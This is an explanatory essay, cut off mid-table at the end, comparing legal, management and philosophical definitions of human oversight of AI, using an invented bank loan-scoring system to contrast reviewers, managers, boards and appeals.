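# Operational, legal and philosophical definitions of human oversight of AI

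## What is meant by oversight of AI, and by an operational definition

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor how an AI system performs and have the power to correct it, or to make someone else correct it. Statutes, company policies and ethics guidelines all call for it, but there is little agreement about what it is beyond that minimum. The European Union's AI Act, the first major law on AI, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, but its *Article 3*, which defines about seventy terms, does not define human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), a group of twenty researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law, complain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that notions of human oversight "lack a common foundational understanding". Manheim and Homewood (2025) warn in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that legal requirements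 may entrench the confusion.

An invented case shows the disagreement over who oversees an AI system. A bank's AI system decides 10,000 personal-loan applications a month by scoring each applicant and approving those above a cut-off. Each decision takes effect after 24 hours unless a reviewer changes it. A lending manager sees weekly totals and can change the cut-off or suspend the system. The board of directors gets a quarterly report. Rejected applicants can ask for a person to reconsider.

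A manager might say that the overseer is the lending manager, not the reviewer. In *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Salgado-Criado (2025) treats oversight as the function that checks and corrects the control system itself, and a bank's control system plausibly includes the staff who handle individual loans as well as the software. On this view, the lending manager oversees the lending operation, and the board is the final overseer. But when Salgado-Criado interviewed ten executives at service companies in Spain, they used "oversight" to mean anything from making the decisions to monitoring them or handling the exceptions.

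A lawyer would probably first ask whom the bank has appointed to oversee the system. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg on the AI Act's requirements. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and those people must be able to intervene while the system is in use, for instance by overriding an output or stopping the system. The bank's reviewer can override an output and its lending manager can stop the system, so the bank could appoint either or both. Lauber-Rönsberg lists examining a contested output as a separate kind of human involvement, and considers the Act's concept of oversight much narrower than her full list. The employee who reconsiders a refusal is therefore probably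 not an overseer in the Act's sense, though a data-protection lawyer may care most about that employee.

A philosopher may answer that oversight depends on more than job titles. In the same seminar report, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz argue that a person's oversight is effective only if the person has enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, and fitting intentions. Accounts of "meaningful human control" add that the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct must trace back to a person who understands it. A month of 21 eight-hour working days contains 10,080 minutes, so a single reviewer who opened every file would have about one minute for each. The reviewer has the power to change a decision, but a minute may not be enough to see that the decision is wrong. If it is not, the philosopher may conclude that nobody is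 really overseeing individual loans.

The three could agree on every fact about the bank and still give it different advice. The manager would spend money on better reports for the lending manager, the lawyer would train the appointed overseers and document their authority, and the philosopher would want to cut the reviewer's caseload first.

Everyone could be right if oversight has several layers, which is roughly the view Gaube and colleagues take. They distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone can halt or change single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches performance over many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned. They add a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. The reviewer fits the real-time layer and the lending manager fits the systemic one. The board fits the compliance layer only loosely, because Gaube and colleagues'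 example is a hospital compliance officer who can order retraining, whereas the board's quarterly report covers some 30,000 loan decisions, nearly all of which have already taken effect. Layers are a sensible way to organise a bank, but they do not settle how much a bank may leave out and still claim that people oversee its AI.

### The basic terms

Much of the writing on oversight distinguishes a human "in" the loop from a human "on" the loop, but people use both phrases loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that "human in the loop" can refer both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test instead. A human is in the loop if no decision is made unless that person contributes to it. A human is on the loop if decisions are made without them by default, but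 they can stop or change those decisions.

By this test the bank's reviewer is on the loop, because the decisions take effect even if the reviewer is ill. If the bank changed one setting so that no decision took effect until the reviewer clicked "confirm", the same reviewer would be in the loop, even if they confirmed every decision without reading it. The phrase describes only a person's position in a process, so someone can be in the loop without doing any good.

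The lending manager is also on the loop, but acts mainly on future decisions, since most of the loans behind a weekly total have gone through by the time the total arrives. The employee who reconsiders a refusal is harder to classify. This person is not a gate for the original decision, but no reconsidered decision is issued without them, so they are in the loop of a second process. Baum and Laux accept that the label therefore depends on which decision process one is considering.

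An override is a person's replacement or cancellation of a system's output. The reviewer who turns a refusal into an approval overrides the system. Lowering the cut-off, as the lending manager does, is not an override because it changes the system's future outputs. People with the authority to override may not feel free to use it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices how EU institutions handle personal data, describes operators who hold back because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Others have no such authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to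 alter how the regulator applied the algorithm. Because the group could watch but not correct anything, its role fell short of oversight even in the minimal sense.

Automation bias is the human tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced readers were also affected. Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias and calls for overseers to be able to stay aware of it. At the bank, a reviewer who sees the word "refuse" before opening the file starts with an answer in mind and has about a minute to find a reason to doubt it.

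Two more terms, provider and deployer, come from the AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in professional life. If the bank bought its loan system from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank built the system for its own lending, it is both. The reviewer, the lending manager and the board all work on the deployer's side, but the provider may well have designed the screen on which the reviewer reads each case.

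### Two senses of "operational definition"

Faced with a vague legal phrase, engineers and managers tend to ask for an operational definition. That request can mean two quite different things.

The older meaning comes from the American physicist Percy Bridgman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had reached before, and the known pressure gauges broke down. It was then unclear what it meant to state a pressure that no instrument could read. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that "the concept is synonymous with a corresponding set of operations". The length of a house, for example, is the number of times a measuring rod can be laid along it, end to end, under specified conditions. Astronomers can't lay a rod to the moon, so they time a beam of light there and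 back. For Bridgman, that different procedure is strictly a different concept and ought to have its own name. He allowed physicists to use the word "length" for both in practice, provided the two procedures gave the same numbers wherever both could be used.

An operational measure of oversight, in this sense, is a stated procedure that yields a number or a yes-or-no answer on whether oversight is happening and how well. A checklist by the EDPS (2026) includes a question on whether an organisation has set performance indicators for oversight, with error detection rate and override frequency as examples.

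The standard objection to Bridgman is that a concept can include more than any one measure of it captures. Suppose that 400 of the bank's 10,000 decisions that month are wrong. One reviewer overrides 300 decisions, all of them wrong. A second reviewer overrides 300 at random, which on average corrects 12 wrong decisions and makes 288 right ones wrong. Both have an override frequency of 3%, but the first leaves the bank with 100 wrong decisions and the second with an average of 676. If oversight were override frequency, the two reviewers would provide equal oversight. The philosopher Donald Gillies argued in 1972 that if the measurement method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is a good one. But the second reviewer is clearly doing harm, so the word "oversight" must already have meant more than override frequency.

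Error detection rate works better here, since it is 75% for the first reviewer and about 3% for the second, but it doesn't count the 288 good decisions that the second reviewer changed for the worse. Measuring it also requires knowing which decisions were wrong. That may be impossible for refused loans, because the bank never learns whether the person it turned away would have repaid. (Salgado-Criado notes the same problem with job applicants whom a firm wrongly rejects.) The bank could lend to a random sample of the people its system refuses and see who repays, but this would be expensive. On a strict reading of Bridgman, "wrongly refused" would have a meaning only if some such test were possible, though the refused applicant's complaint seems to make sense even without one.

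The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a further objection, that a separate concept for every procedure would leave science with an unmanageable number of concepts. Oversight would have the same problem, with one kind for each indicator on a bank's dashboard. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that his statement equating meanings with operations, if read out of context, was "obviously going too far".

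A more modest and more useful version of the idea survived. The psychologist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding, without denying that hunger is a feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later psychologists came to treat operational definitions as provisional tools that fix part of a concept's meaning for an investigation. The bank can likewise use an override count as one piece of evidence about oversight, and should drop or supplement it when it misleads.

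The second meaning comes from operations management, the discipline concerned with running an organisation's everyday processes. Salgado-Criado uses "operational" in this sense when calling for "an operational definition of human oversight". The resulting definition places oversight within the organisation, as a check on whatever controls the work, but does not by itself provide a measurement. The two senses are easily confused because a manager who runs a process usually wants figures about it, and Salgado-Criado's article also discusses thresholds and performance metrics. An organisation can nonetheless satisfy one sense without the other. The bank may give a lending manager full authority but have no procedure for telling whether the manager's interventions improve anything, or it may compute override frequency every night but give nobody the job of acting on it.

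Both senses of "operational" matter below, so each has its own name. "Operations-management definition" refers to Salgado-Criado's account of oversight as a function, and "operational measure" refers to the kind of procedure Bridgman meant.

### Five questions for any definition

Definitions of oversight are easier to compare if we ask the same questions about each. Does the overseer oversee a single decision, the software, or the whole lending operation? Who is the overseer? Does the overseer act before a decision takes effect, after it, or in advance by setting limits? What is the purpose of the oversight? What counts as success? Gaube and colleagues list similar open questions about the goals and activities of oversight, who is qualified to do it, and the conditions under which it is effective.

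Under the EDPS's working definition, at least one human operator must oversee the operations and decisions of an automated system. Oversight can happen at several stages, but the EDPS concentrates on real time, when a person can still step in before an output takes effect. The purpose of oversight is to prevent or mitigate harm, promote fairness and improve decisions. This account fits the bank's reviewer but largely leaves out the lending manager's weekly totals.

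The hardest question is what counts as success. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when the person's involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. But in a month when the bank's system makes no mistakes, an attentive reviewer and an inattentive one would both override nothing, and the outcomes would be identical. Baum and Laux maintain that the attentive reviewer is still not idle, because they would have stopped a bad decision had there been one. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, a standard the attentive reviewer could meet even in that month. To find out which kind of reviewer it has, the bank would need evidence other than the month's results, such as how the reviewer handles deliberately wrong decisions added to the queue.

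## The operations-management definition of oversight

Salgado-Criado starts with the organisation, whereas most accounts of human oversight start with a person watching a machine. He first asks what job oversight does in a business, whether or not the business uses AI, and then who or what should do that job. His answer borrows from control engineering, which is based on the feedback loop.

### The control loop and the function above it

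In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained feedback using a ship's steering engine. When the helmsman turns the wheel, the tiller is briefly out of line with it. That gap opens steam valves, the steam moves the tiller, and the valves close once the tiller has caught up. If friction slows the tiller, the gap lets in more steam, so the tiller still ends up where the helmsman wanted it.

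A control loop of this kind has three main parts: a system to steer, an observer that measures what the system does, and a controller that compares the measurement with the aim and acts on the system. In the invented bank, the system is the lending to applicants and borrowers. The observer is whatever records approvals, repayments and defaults. The controller is the scoring software with its cut-off, plus any staff who help to decide applications. A controller needs some model of how the system will respond to it. AI software learns that model implicitly in training, so nobody can check whether it still fits the system simply by reading it.

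Salgado-Criado uses "control" for the parts of an organisation that directly influence how a system behaves, and "oversight" for how the organisation makes sure that this control is good enough. In a factory, for example, the control system is the processes, staff and rules that run production, and a quality assurance committee oversees it by monitoring and correcting the output. He calls oversight "meta-control, a control system for the control system itself". The committee steers the whole production loop through a feedback loop of its own.

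It follows that a person who takes part in every decision is part of the controller, not an overseer, however senior or careful they are. Salgado-Criado argues that someone inside the loop lacks the independence and perspective to judge it, and that people who work with algorithms get tired and stressed, so somebody must also check the person and software together. He adds that a company may put a person in the loop just to have someone to answer for whatever the loop does. He calls this a "fundamental flaw in governance design" because it can shield the people who made the decisions.

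This rules out much of what companies might call human oversight. The legal and computing scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale distinguish software that combines several people's judgements into one decision, software that advises a person who then decides, and software that handles routine cases and passes the rest to staff. Salgado-Criado counts the people in all three arrangements as part of control rather than oversight. Manheim and Homewood, by contrast, group oversight and control together as "supervision", and the EDPS (2025) considers an operator who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene to be exercising oversight.

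Besides standing outside the loop, an overseer must be able to take control away from the current system or change how it works. An analyst at the bank who charts default rates every week is only part of the observer if nobody has to act on the charts.

Finally, these control loops are nested. Anyone who monitors a team that uses AI oversees that team, whatever their job title. This could be a production manager, or a commercial director whose staff set prices with an AI model. The board oversees the manager in turn, so the manager is an overseer to the team but part of the control system to the board. Laws and regulators form further loops around the company. If one level is missing, the next one up has to do its work, usually late and informally. Without a lending manager, for example, the bank's board would have to spot a fault from its quarterly report. If nobody inside the company notices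 a fault, a regulator or the market will eventually correct it, perhaps with much more disruption.

Salgado-Criado thinks operations managers are the natural overseers of AI. A board is usually too far from the software to see what it is doing, while the team that uses it every day is inside the loop.

### Monitoring mode and response mode

The overseer alternates between two modes. In monitoring mode, the overseer assesses results, filters out routine ones and gets an alert when a figure crosses a warning threshold. Dashboards usually show several figures at once, such as profit, safety and fairness, some with soft limits and some with hard ones. In response mode, the overseer can isolate particular cases, override decisions, steer the controller back to a safe state or, in an extreme case, shut it down.

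Suppose the bank's system normally approves 60% of applications. The lending manager sets a warning at 55% and a hard limit at 50%. One week the rate drops to 54%, and the manager finds that a software update has started to record part-time wages as zero. The manager could isolate the affected cases by holding back part-time workers' applications for staff to decide. Reversing the wrong refusals would be an override. Going back to the previous version of the software would return the controller to a safe state. If nobody could tell how far the fault had spread, the manager might stop all automated decisions.

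A lending manager can do this by hand because a day's delay is tolerable. When a system moves too fast for that, Salgado-Criado recommends automatic alarms and containment to stabilise it while people redesign the model.

Intervening more often or more forcefully can make things worse. Wiener pointed out that when there is a delay in the feedback loop, too abrupt a correction makes the rudder overshoot. The next correction overshoots the other way, and the mechanism can swing back and forth until it breaks down. A bank faces a long delay too, since a borrower may default many months after approval. A manager who raises the cut-off every week because defaults are still climbing will turn away many good borrowers before the first rise has any visible effect, and may then lower the cut-off too far.

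### Beer's nested systems and Sheridan's supervisors

The idea of nested loops owes much to Stafford Beer, a British management theorist and former production controller of a steelworks. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) describes a 30-year search for what makes a system, such as an animal, a company or a state, "capable of independent existence". He concluded that every such system needs five interacting subsystems. One consists of the parts that do the work, and the others hold those parts together and adapt the whole to its surroundings. Each working part is itself a viable system with five subsystems of its own.

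Beer relied on a law formulated by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, which holds that a regulator can keep results steady only if it has enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances that reach it. An overseer must therefore be able to modify control in enough different ways to correct the faults that arise. If the lending manager can change only the cut-off, the manager can't properly repair a fault that affects part-time workers alone. Lowering the cut-off would let some of them through, along with many full-time applicants whom the bank was right to refuse.

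Salgado-Criado cites Wiener and Beer but not the American engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose work on supervisory control is closely related to his own. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, report on a workshop about people who run power plants, aircraft and other semi-automatic systems through computers. They compare such a person to a boss with intelligent staff. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does while making small adjustments, intervenes when necessary, and learns from experience to plan better. Salgado-Criado's two modes correspond to monitoring and intervening. But Sheridan's supervisor also instructs the computer, and someone who does that all day is at least partly steering the process. On Salgado-Criado's view, somebody else should check how well the supervisor and the computer work together.

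Sheridan and Hennessy also identify a drawback of putting the overseer at a higher level. The levels of a hierarchy are only loosely coupled, which is efficient when all is going well but can make it very hard for the supervisor to work out the system's state when something goes wrong. The distance that gives Salgado-Criado's overseer independence could therefore leave the overseer poorly informed during a failure. Salgado-Criado seems aware of the trade-off, since he remarks that people close to an AI system are better able to answer questions about its behaviour.

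### What the executives described

Between March and May 2023, Salgado-Criado interviewed ten executives based in Spain online for about an hour each. Three directed data science, three ran operations, two were commercial managers, one directed research and development, and one managed human resources. Their companies used AI to forecast demand and set prices for airlines and hotels, to manage risk and predict customer losses at banks, to plan retail discounts and catalogue products, and to choose hotel marketing content. Only the banking executives said they were responsible for uses the AI Act treats as high-risk. For comparison, he also interviewed a nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist.

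He conducted the interviews in two batches of five, coded the transcripts for recurring themes, and judged after the second batch that no new themes were emerging. The method was a form of grounded theory, in which a researcher builds categories from the interviews rather than testing a prior hypothesis. Because the executives meant such different things by "oversight", he introduced the control loop to give them a shared vocabulary. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that managers would separate oversight from control without prompting, and he presents the framework as an aid to analysis, not as something the interviews confirmed.

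The analysis produced five dimensions that a company should consider when it designs oversight, one of which is the significance of the decisions. A single decision, such as closing a shop, may matter a great deal, or thousands of small ones, such as setting prices, may matter together. Companies often preferred a group to monitor a system's overall behaviour and an individual to scrutinise particular decisions. Significance also depends on circumstances. One interviewee recalled that during the pandemic a bank relaxed its loan rules and let businesses delay payments, and that many small companies survived as a result. In another case, a customer wrote to a bank, with heavy irony, "You must be proud of what you just did", and the bank's software classified the message as "joyful".

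Goals are another dimension of oversight, as overseers sometimes change what an algorithm is asked to do even when it is working as designed. A retail chain's algorithm set prices to maximise margins, but store managers sometimes needed to clear excess stock, so staff had to change the model directly. A hotel company used an algorithm to select photos for online travel agencies. It kept choosing pictures of young women in swimming pools, which brought in bookings, but the company adjusted the algorithm because the pictures didn't suit its brand.

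The complexity of the system and the model limits what an overseer can see and change. Each day, a hotel chain may set a price for every combination of hotel, room type, rate type and future date. With 100 hotels, five room types, four rate types and a year of dates, that would be 730,000 prices a day, so a person can look only at exceptions. Some causes of a bad result are also outside the overseer's control, such as an ugly dress that, as someone in fashion retail pointed out, won't sell even at a well-chosen price.

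The interviewees also discussed skills, including knowledge of the business, technical knowledge, independence and resilience. A retail analyst called the sales season "fun but a very stressful period", because an analyst's choices then have a direct effect on the business. When a system is new, overseers examine many cases and may trust it too little. Once it has performed well for a while, they turn to aggregate figures and may trust it too much. Salgado-Criado recommends practice in simulators, as in the nuclear industry, and suggests that overseers and operators could swap roles to understand each other's work. Swapping could undermine their independence, though, if overseers had to check decisions they had made as operators.

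The remaining dimension is organisational culture and accountability. Every company in the study assigned oversight to a person, mainly because it wanted someone to answer for the results. But results are a poor guide to how well that person did. An airline interviewee pointed out that no mathematical model had anticipated the pandemic. Salgado-Criado concludes that companies should not judge oversight purely by its consequences, but finds that they often evaluate analysts on business performance.

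Ten interviews in one country can't show how common any of this is, and Salgado-Criado says their purpose was to generate hypotheses. He defends studying mostly low-risk uses by arguing that risk is a continuum and that every AI system needs oversight, if only to catch poor performance. He adds that managers of high-risk systems tend to talk mainly about compliance, which would have hidden the technical and commercial side of the job. That is a fair reason to study hotels and shops first, but he also expects conflicts between business priorities and people's health, safety or rights to be sharper in high-risk uses, where he has the least evidence. The study also didn't measure whether oversight improved decisions.

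### The bank's reviewer and its lending manager

The lending manager, who watches the whole lending loop from outside, fits the definition well. The reviewer is harder to classify. Under Baum and Laux's test, the reviewer is on the loop, but Salgado-Criado asks whether the person is involved in every decision cycle. By that criterion, a reviewer who works through all 10,000 files a month is part of the controller, even if the job is recorded as oversight in the bank's files.

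Now suppose the bank sends the reviewer only the 200 oddest cases. Salgado-Criado is less clear about this. When he discusses the interviews, he counts responding to individual alarms as oversight, and he says the overseer of a hotel's prices will look at a specific situation only if the system flags it. But he classes Binns and Veale's third arrangement, in which staff handle the cases that software sets aside, as control. His rule of thumb is that if a process needs people often, they belong to the control system and someone else should oversee them, but he does not specify how often.

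A better test may be whether the reviewer gets the fault behind a flagged case repaired. Suppose that 30 of the 200 cases involve part-time workers whose wages the system has recorded as zero. Approving them one by one produces 30 good decisions, but the same fault will cause more bad ones next month. A reviewer who asks why the cases look alike, and can get the income field repaired, has corrected the controller. This test keeps Salgado-Criado's main idea without depending on a count of cases. It also means that the bank could make a reviewer an overseer, at least for part of the week, by giving that person the time and authority to have faults repaired.

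### Profit, fairness and the refused applicant

Salgado-Criado insists that oversight is about more than safety. It should also check whether a system meets its business and technical goals, and for many low-risk systems this is its main purpose. The difficulty comes when the goals conflict. Suppose that the lending manager can choose between three versions of the scoring model:

| Version | Monthly profit | Gap between men's and women's approval rates |
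|---|---|---|
| A | €1,000,000 | 12 percentage points |
| B | €900,000 | 5 percentage points |
| C | €850,000 | 8 percentage points |

Version C is worse than B on both goals, so the manager can discard it. A and B lie on the Pareto frontier, where improving on one goal means giving up some of another. Salgado-Criado expects overseers to work within such trade-offs, but his definition includes no rule for choosing between A and B.

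Salgado-Criado's answer is that companies should agree on their goals early, attach a measurable indicator to each, and define "red lines" in advance. If the bank limits the gap to 6 points, it cannot use version A, however profitable it is. But researchers have proposed several measures of fairness, and some of them are impossible to satisfy together. Salgado-Criado notes that the AI Act does not specify values for such measures and leaves deployers to define their own acceptable ranges. The bank therefore decides how large a gap is acceptable, even though it would earn an extra €100,000 a month from version A.

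Beer's critics raised a similar problem decades ago. Thomas (2006), in *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*, reviews the reaction to Beer's work for the Chilean government, which tried to use the model to help run the national economy in the early 1970s. Patrick Rivett asked, "Who controls the controller?" Werner Ulrich objected that the model explains how an organisation stays stable but not where its purposes come from. Thomas defends Beer and argues that the critics ignored what Beer had written about freedom. Salgado-Criado could reply to Rivett that there is always another loop above. Ulrich's objection is harder to answer, because Salgado-Criado describes the goals of oversight as "coincident with the goals of the control system", and if every loop has the same goals, adding more loops will not reveal that the goals are wrong.

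His interviewees did more than this phrase suggests. The hotel company gave up some effective photos, and the retail chain gave margins lower priority when stores had too much stock. Some executives wanted overseers to weigh customer satisfaction against revenue. All of these revise a system's goals, but a company has its own reasons to make such revisions, and none of the quoted cases shows an overseer accepting lower profits to protect someone's legal rights.

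In the framework, a person affected by a decision is mainly a stakeholder whose interests the overseer should take into account. A refused applicant might want much more, but the definition gives them no right to an explanation and no way to trigger response mode themselves. If the bank tolerates an error rate of 4% and the system stays at 3%, every indicator is within its limits and the loop is working properly by the bank's standard, though the roughly 300 people who got a wrong decision that month may reasonably disagree.

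Salgado-Criado does criticise companies that can't explain a model's refusals and respond by asking the customer for more and more documents, without ever announcing a decision. He thinks this harms customers twice, since they get neither an explanation nor a clear idea of where they stand. He also mentions Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews appeals against the company's content moderation, as one layer of an oversight system. The definition allows a bank to add its own appeals layer but doesn't require it.

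Salgado-Criado argues against appointing a second overseer responsible only for safety and rights. He would have companies add legal and ethical parameters to the oversight they already carry out, because a separate safety function could conflict with business oversight and because building on existing practice makes compliance cheaper. His argument has some merit. Few companies would pay for a second overseer to review hotel photos. At the bank, the lending manager knows the operation and can change the cut-off tomorrow, while a safety officer in another department might hear about the 12-point gap weeks later and then have to persuade the manager to act.

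The argument is weaker for loans. Merging the two functions keeps the conflict between profit and fairness and gives one person the job of settling it. If the bank pays the lending manager according to loan profits, the manager has a reason to prefer version A, and it is nobody else's job to object. Salgado-Criado himself warns that organisational pressure can bias overseers and says that the organisation must guarantee their independence. Under his nested loops, the board could address this without a second function by setting the 6-point limit itself, forbidding the manager to change it, and no longer tying the manager's pay to profit. But the board answers to shareholders, and it would have to want the smaller gap more than the extra €100,000 a month.

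## Oversight, control and taking part in the decision

Salgado-Criado counts the bank's reviewer as part of the control system if the reviewer works through every file. The same person would be an overseer under many official definitions. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "human oversight" to mean "human control and monitoring of AI systems" in their draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). In 2019 an EU expert group listed human-in-the-loop arrangements among the degrees of oversight, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

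The label affects who else the bank needs. If the reviewer is an overseer, the bank already has some oversight of individual loans. If the reviewer is part of control, someone else must still oversee the reviewer and the software together. Among researchers who want a sharper distinction, some go by when a person acts and at what level of the organisation, and others by what would happen if that person did nothing.

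### Lines drawn by timing and level

Management researchers were trying to distinguish oversight from control before AI made the problem urgent. Cullen and Brennan (2017), in *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight*, interviewed 21 directors of investment funds in Ireland, none of whom described their role as control. One said, "It's oversight; it cannot be control". A fund typically has no employees. Its promoter, the firm that launches it, selects the directors and makes the main decisions, and contractors do the work. The board watches from a distance and can change things only through others.

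Cullen and Brennan sort roles by whether people directly observe the work and can directly act on it. People who do both exercise control. Those who observe directly without acting are monitoring, and those who observe only indirectly and cannot act themselves exercise oversight. The economist Edward Herman, whose definition of control they cite, treated the power to constrain as a form of control and counted even a veto over appointments as such a power.

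By this test, anyone at the bank who can personally change a loan or the cut-off has more than oversight. The test seems too narrow for AI, where people usually want an overseer who can stop the system. It also counts some people as overseers who may have no real influence. Cullen and Brennan found that a fund board's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the promoter is willing to cooperate, and a board whose promoter ignores it can't get anything corrected.

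Manheim and Homewood take from this work the contrast between acting directly and watching others act, and they also consider when people act. They start from a grid that other researchers had devised for autonomous weapons. It sorts measures by type (technical, sociotechnical or governance) and by timing (before, during or after use). Control covers the technical and sociotechnical measures taken before or during use, which they describe as "operational management and technical methods" for preventing failures. Oversight is whatever people do after the fact, at the level of policy and governance, or both. A loan limit programmed into the bank's software is control, and so is a rule that the reviewer must confirm every decision. The board's quarterly review is oversight because it takes place after the decisions and at the level of governance.

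They then distinguish active oversight, in which people monitor the system in real time and intervene or repair failures, from passive oversight, in which nobody watches continuously. Either can be preventative or remedial. Before launch, the bank might hire a "red team" to try to make the system fail by feeding it awkward applications, which is active and preventative. An alarm that calls the lending manager when approvals suddenly drop is passive and preventative. Reviewing last month's refusals and reversing the wrong ones is remedial, as is compensating the applicants. Reports of accidents and near misses may not prevent or repair the failures they describe, but they can help the bank and its competitors avoid later ones.

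Two of the scheme's examples don't fit easily under a definition of oversight as after the fact or a matter of governance, because a red team works before the system is used and people who monitor in real time work during use. The examples probably share a division of labour in which oversight finds failures and control stops them. Manheim and Homewood accept that preventative oversight ultimately requires control. The alarm, for example, is useless unless the lending manager can then suspend the system.

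They also propose a five-level maturity model, adapted from one by Microsoft, whose levels range from teams that never define their risks to teams that publish their risks and safeguards before any use, even internal.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux mainly distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role in the decision. On their definition, a person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process always produces a decision by default, but the person can step in to prevent, modify or override it, or to change the process itself. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

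A widely used scale of automation obscures this distinction. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. This is one small step on the scale, but Baum and Laux consider it a change in kind. Suppose the reviewer gets through only 6,000 of the month's 10,000 files. A sign-off rule leaves the other 4,000 applicants waiting, while a veto rule lets their decisions take effect unread. If 4% of decisions are wrong, that includes about 160 of the unread ones. The bank has to choose between delay and unchecked errors, but this choice isn't visible on a scale that ranks only how much the machine does.

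People on the loop can be classified by when they are involved. In synchronous involvement, a person can intervene before an individual decision takes effect. In asynchronous involvement, a person reviews what has happened and changes how the system will behave in future. In anticipatory involvement, a person sets limits in advance on how the system may act. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month field study, classifies its own setting as asynchronous because people there reviewed the system periodically.

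The bank's 24-hour window counts as synchronous, despite its length, because the reviewer can still stop the decision in question. Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency". Their own example is a process that releases decisions only after somebody has reviewed the batch. This is a less clear example than the bank's veto, because a review that has to happen before release looks like a gate.

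Anticipatory involvement needs further conditions, because otherwise any engineer who ever chose a setting would count as being on the loop. Baum and Laux require that the limits apply to a live process, that they suit a particular context rather than the system in general, and above all that people can inspect the results and revise the limits, since a limit that nobody can revise is just part of the design. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop this idea for AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review each one.

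### Whether an overseer can be in the loop

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor a process and intervene if necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks that AI creates. They infer that oversight implies being on the loop, which means that an overseer, as such, is not a necessary link in the chain that produces decisions. Having to click "approve" 10,000 times a month does not by itself make a reviewer an overseer.

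*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, an earlier paper by Laux (2023), drew the line differently, distinguishing two degrees of oversight. First-degree overseers have counterfactual influence, meaning the initial decision could have been different because of them, such as a doctor who weighs an AI system's diagnosis before choosing a treatment. Second-degree overseers correct a decision afterwards, through reviews, audits or appeals. At Meta, content moderators who decide whether a post stays up are first-degree overseers. The company's Oversight Board is a second-degree overseer, and in 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta had removed. The doctor and the moderators count as overseers in the 2023 paper, but under the 2026 definitions, a person whose contribution the decision requires is in the loop and would need a separate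 corrective role to be an overseer.

The newer view is also hard to reconcile with some of the law. Article 14(5) of the AI Act, part of the article on human oversight, generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, which makes those two people gates. This does not refute Baum and Laux, who do not claim to be explaining the Act's terms, but a lawyer who adopted their usage would need to note the difference.

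Someone can be in the loop without providing any check. This is their best argument, but it shows only that being in the loop is not enough for oversight. A reviewer who must approve every loan can read each file carefully and refuse the bad ones. This prevents the same harm as a careful reviewer's veto, so it would be odd to say that only the reviewer with the veto is overseeing anything.

Baum and Laux can reply that one person may hold two roles. The driver of a self-driving car may be in the loop for the destination, which the car cannot choose, and on the loop for the route, which the driver can override. The careful reviewer might likewise be both a gate for each loan and an overseer of the software. But they warn that a person whose work keeps a process running may lose the critical distance needed to judge it. Where nobody else can oversee individual decisions, they recommend that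 the system show where this person's judgements differ from an independent benchmark, and that someone independent review the overall pattern of decisions.

Being outside the loop does not guarantee critical distance either. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. The system raises alerts by default, so the clinician is on the loop and can override its priorities. After long use, the clinician may have learned to judge danger by the system's criteria, and will tend to miss what it misses. This complicates Salgado-Criado's case for an outside overseer. A lending manager who has spent three years reading the system's risk categories is outside the loop but may no longer have an independent idea of what makes a borrower risky.

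### Five arrangements at the bank

The proposals are easiest to compare when applied to particular cases. The first three arrangements below are a sign-off rule, the 24-hour veto, and the lending manager who receives weekly totals and can change the cut-off. In the fourth, the board forbids the system from approving any loan above €25,000. In the fifth, a refused applicant asks an employee to reconsider.

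| Arrangement | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux | Laux | Salgado-Criado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sign-off | Control | In the loop | First-degree oversight | Control |
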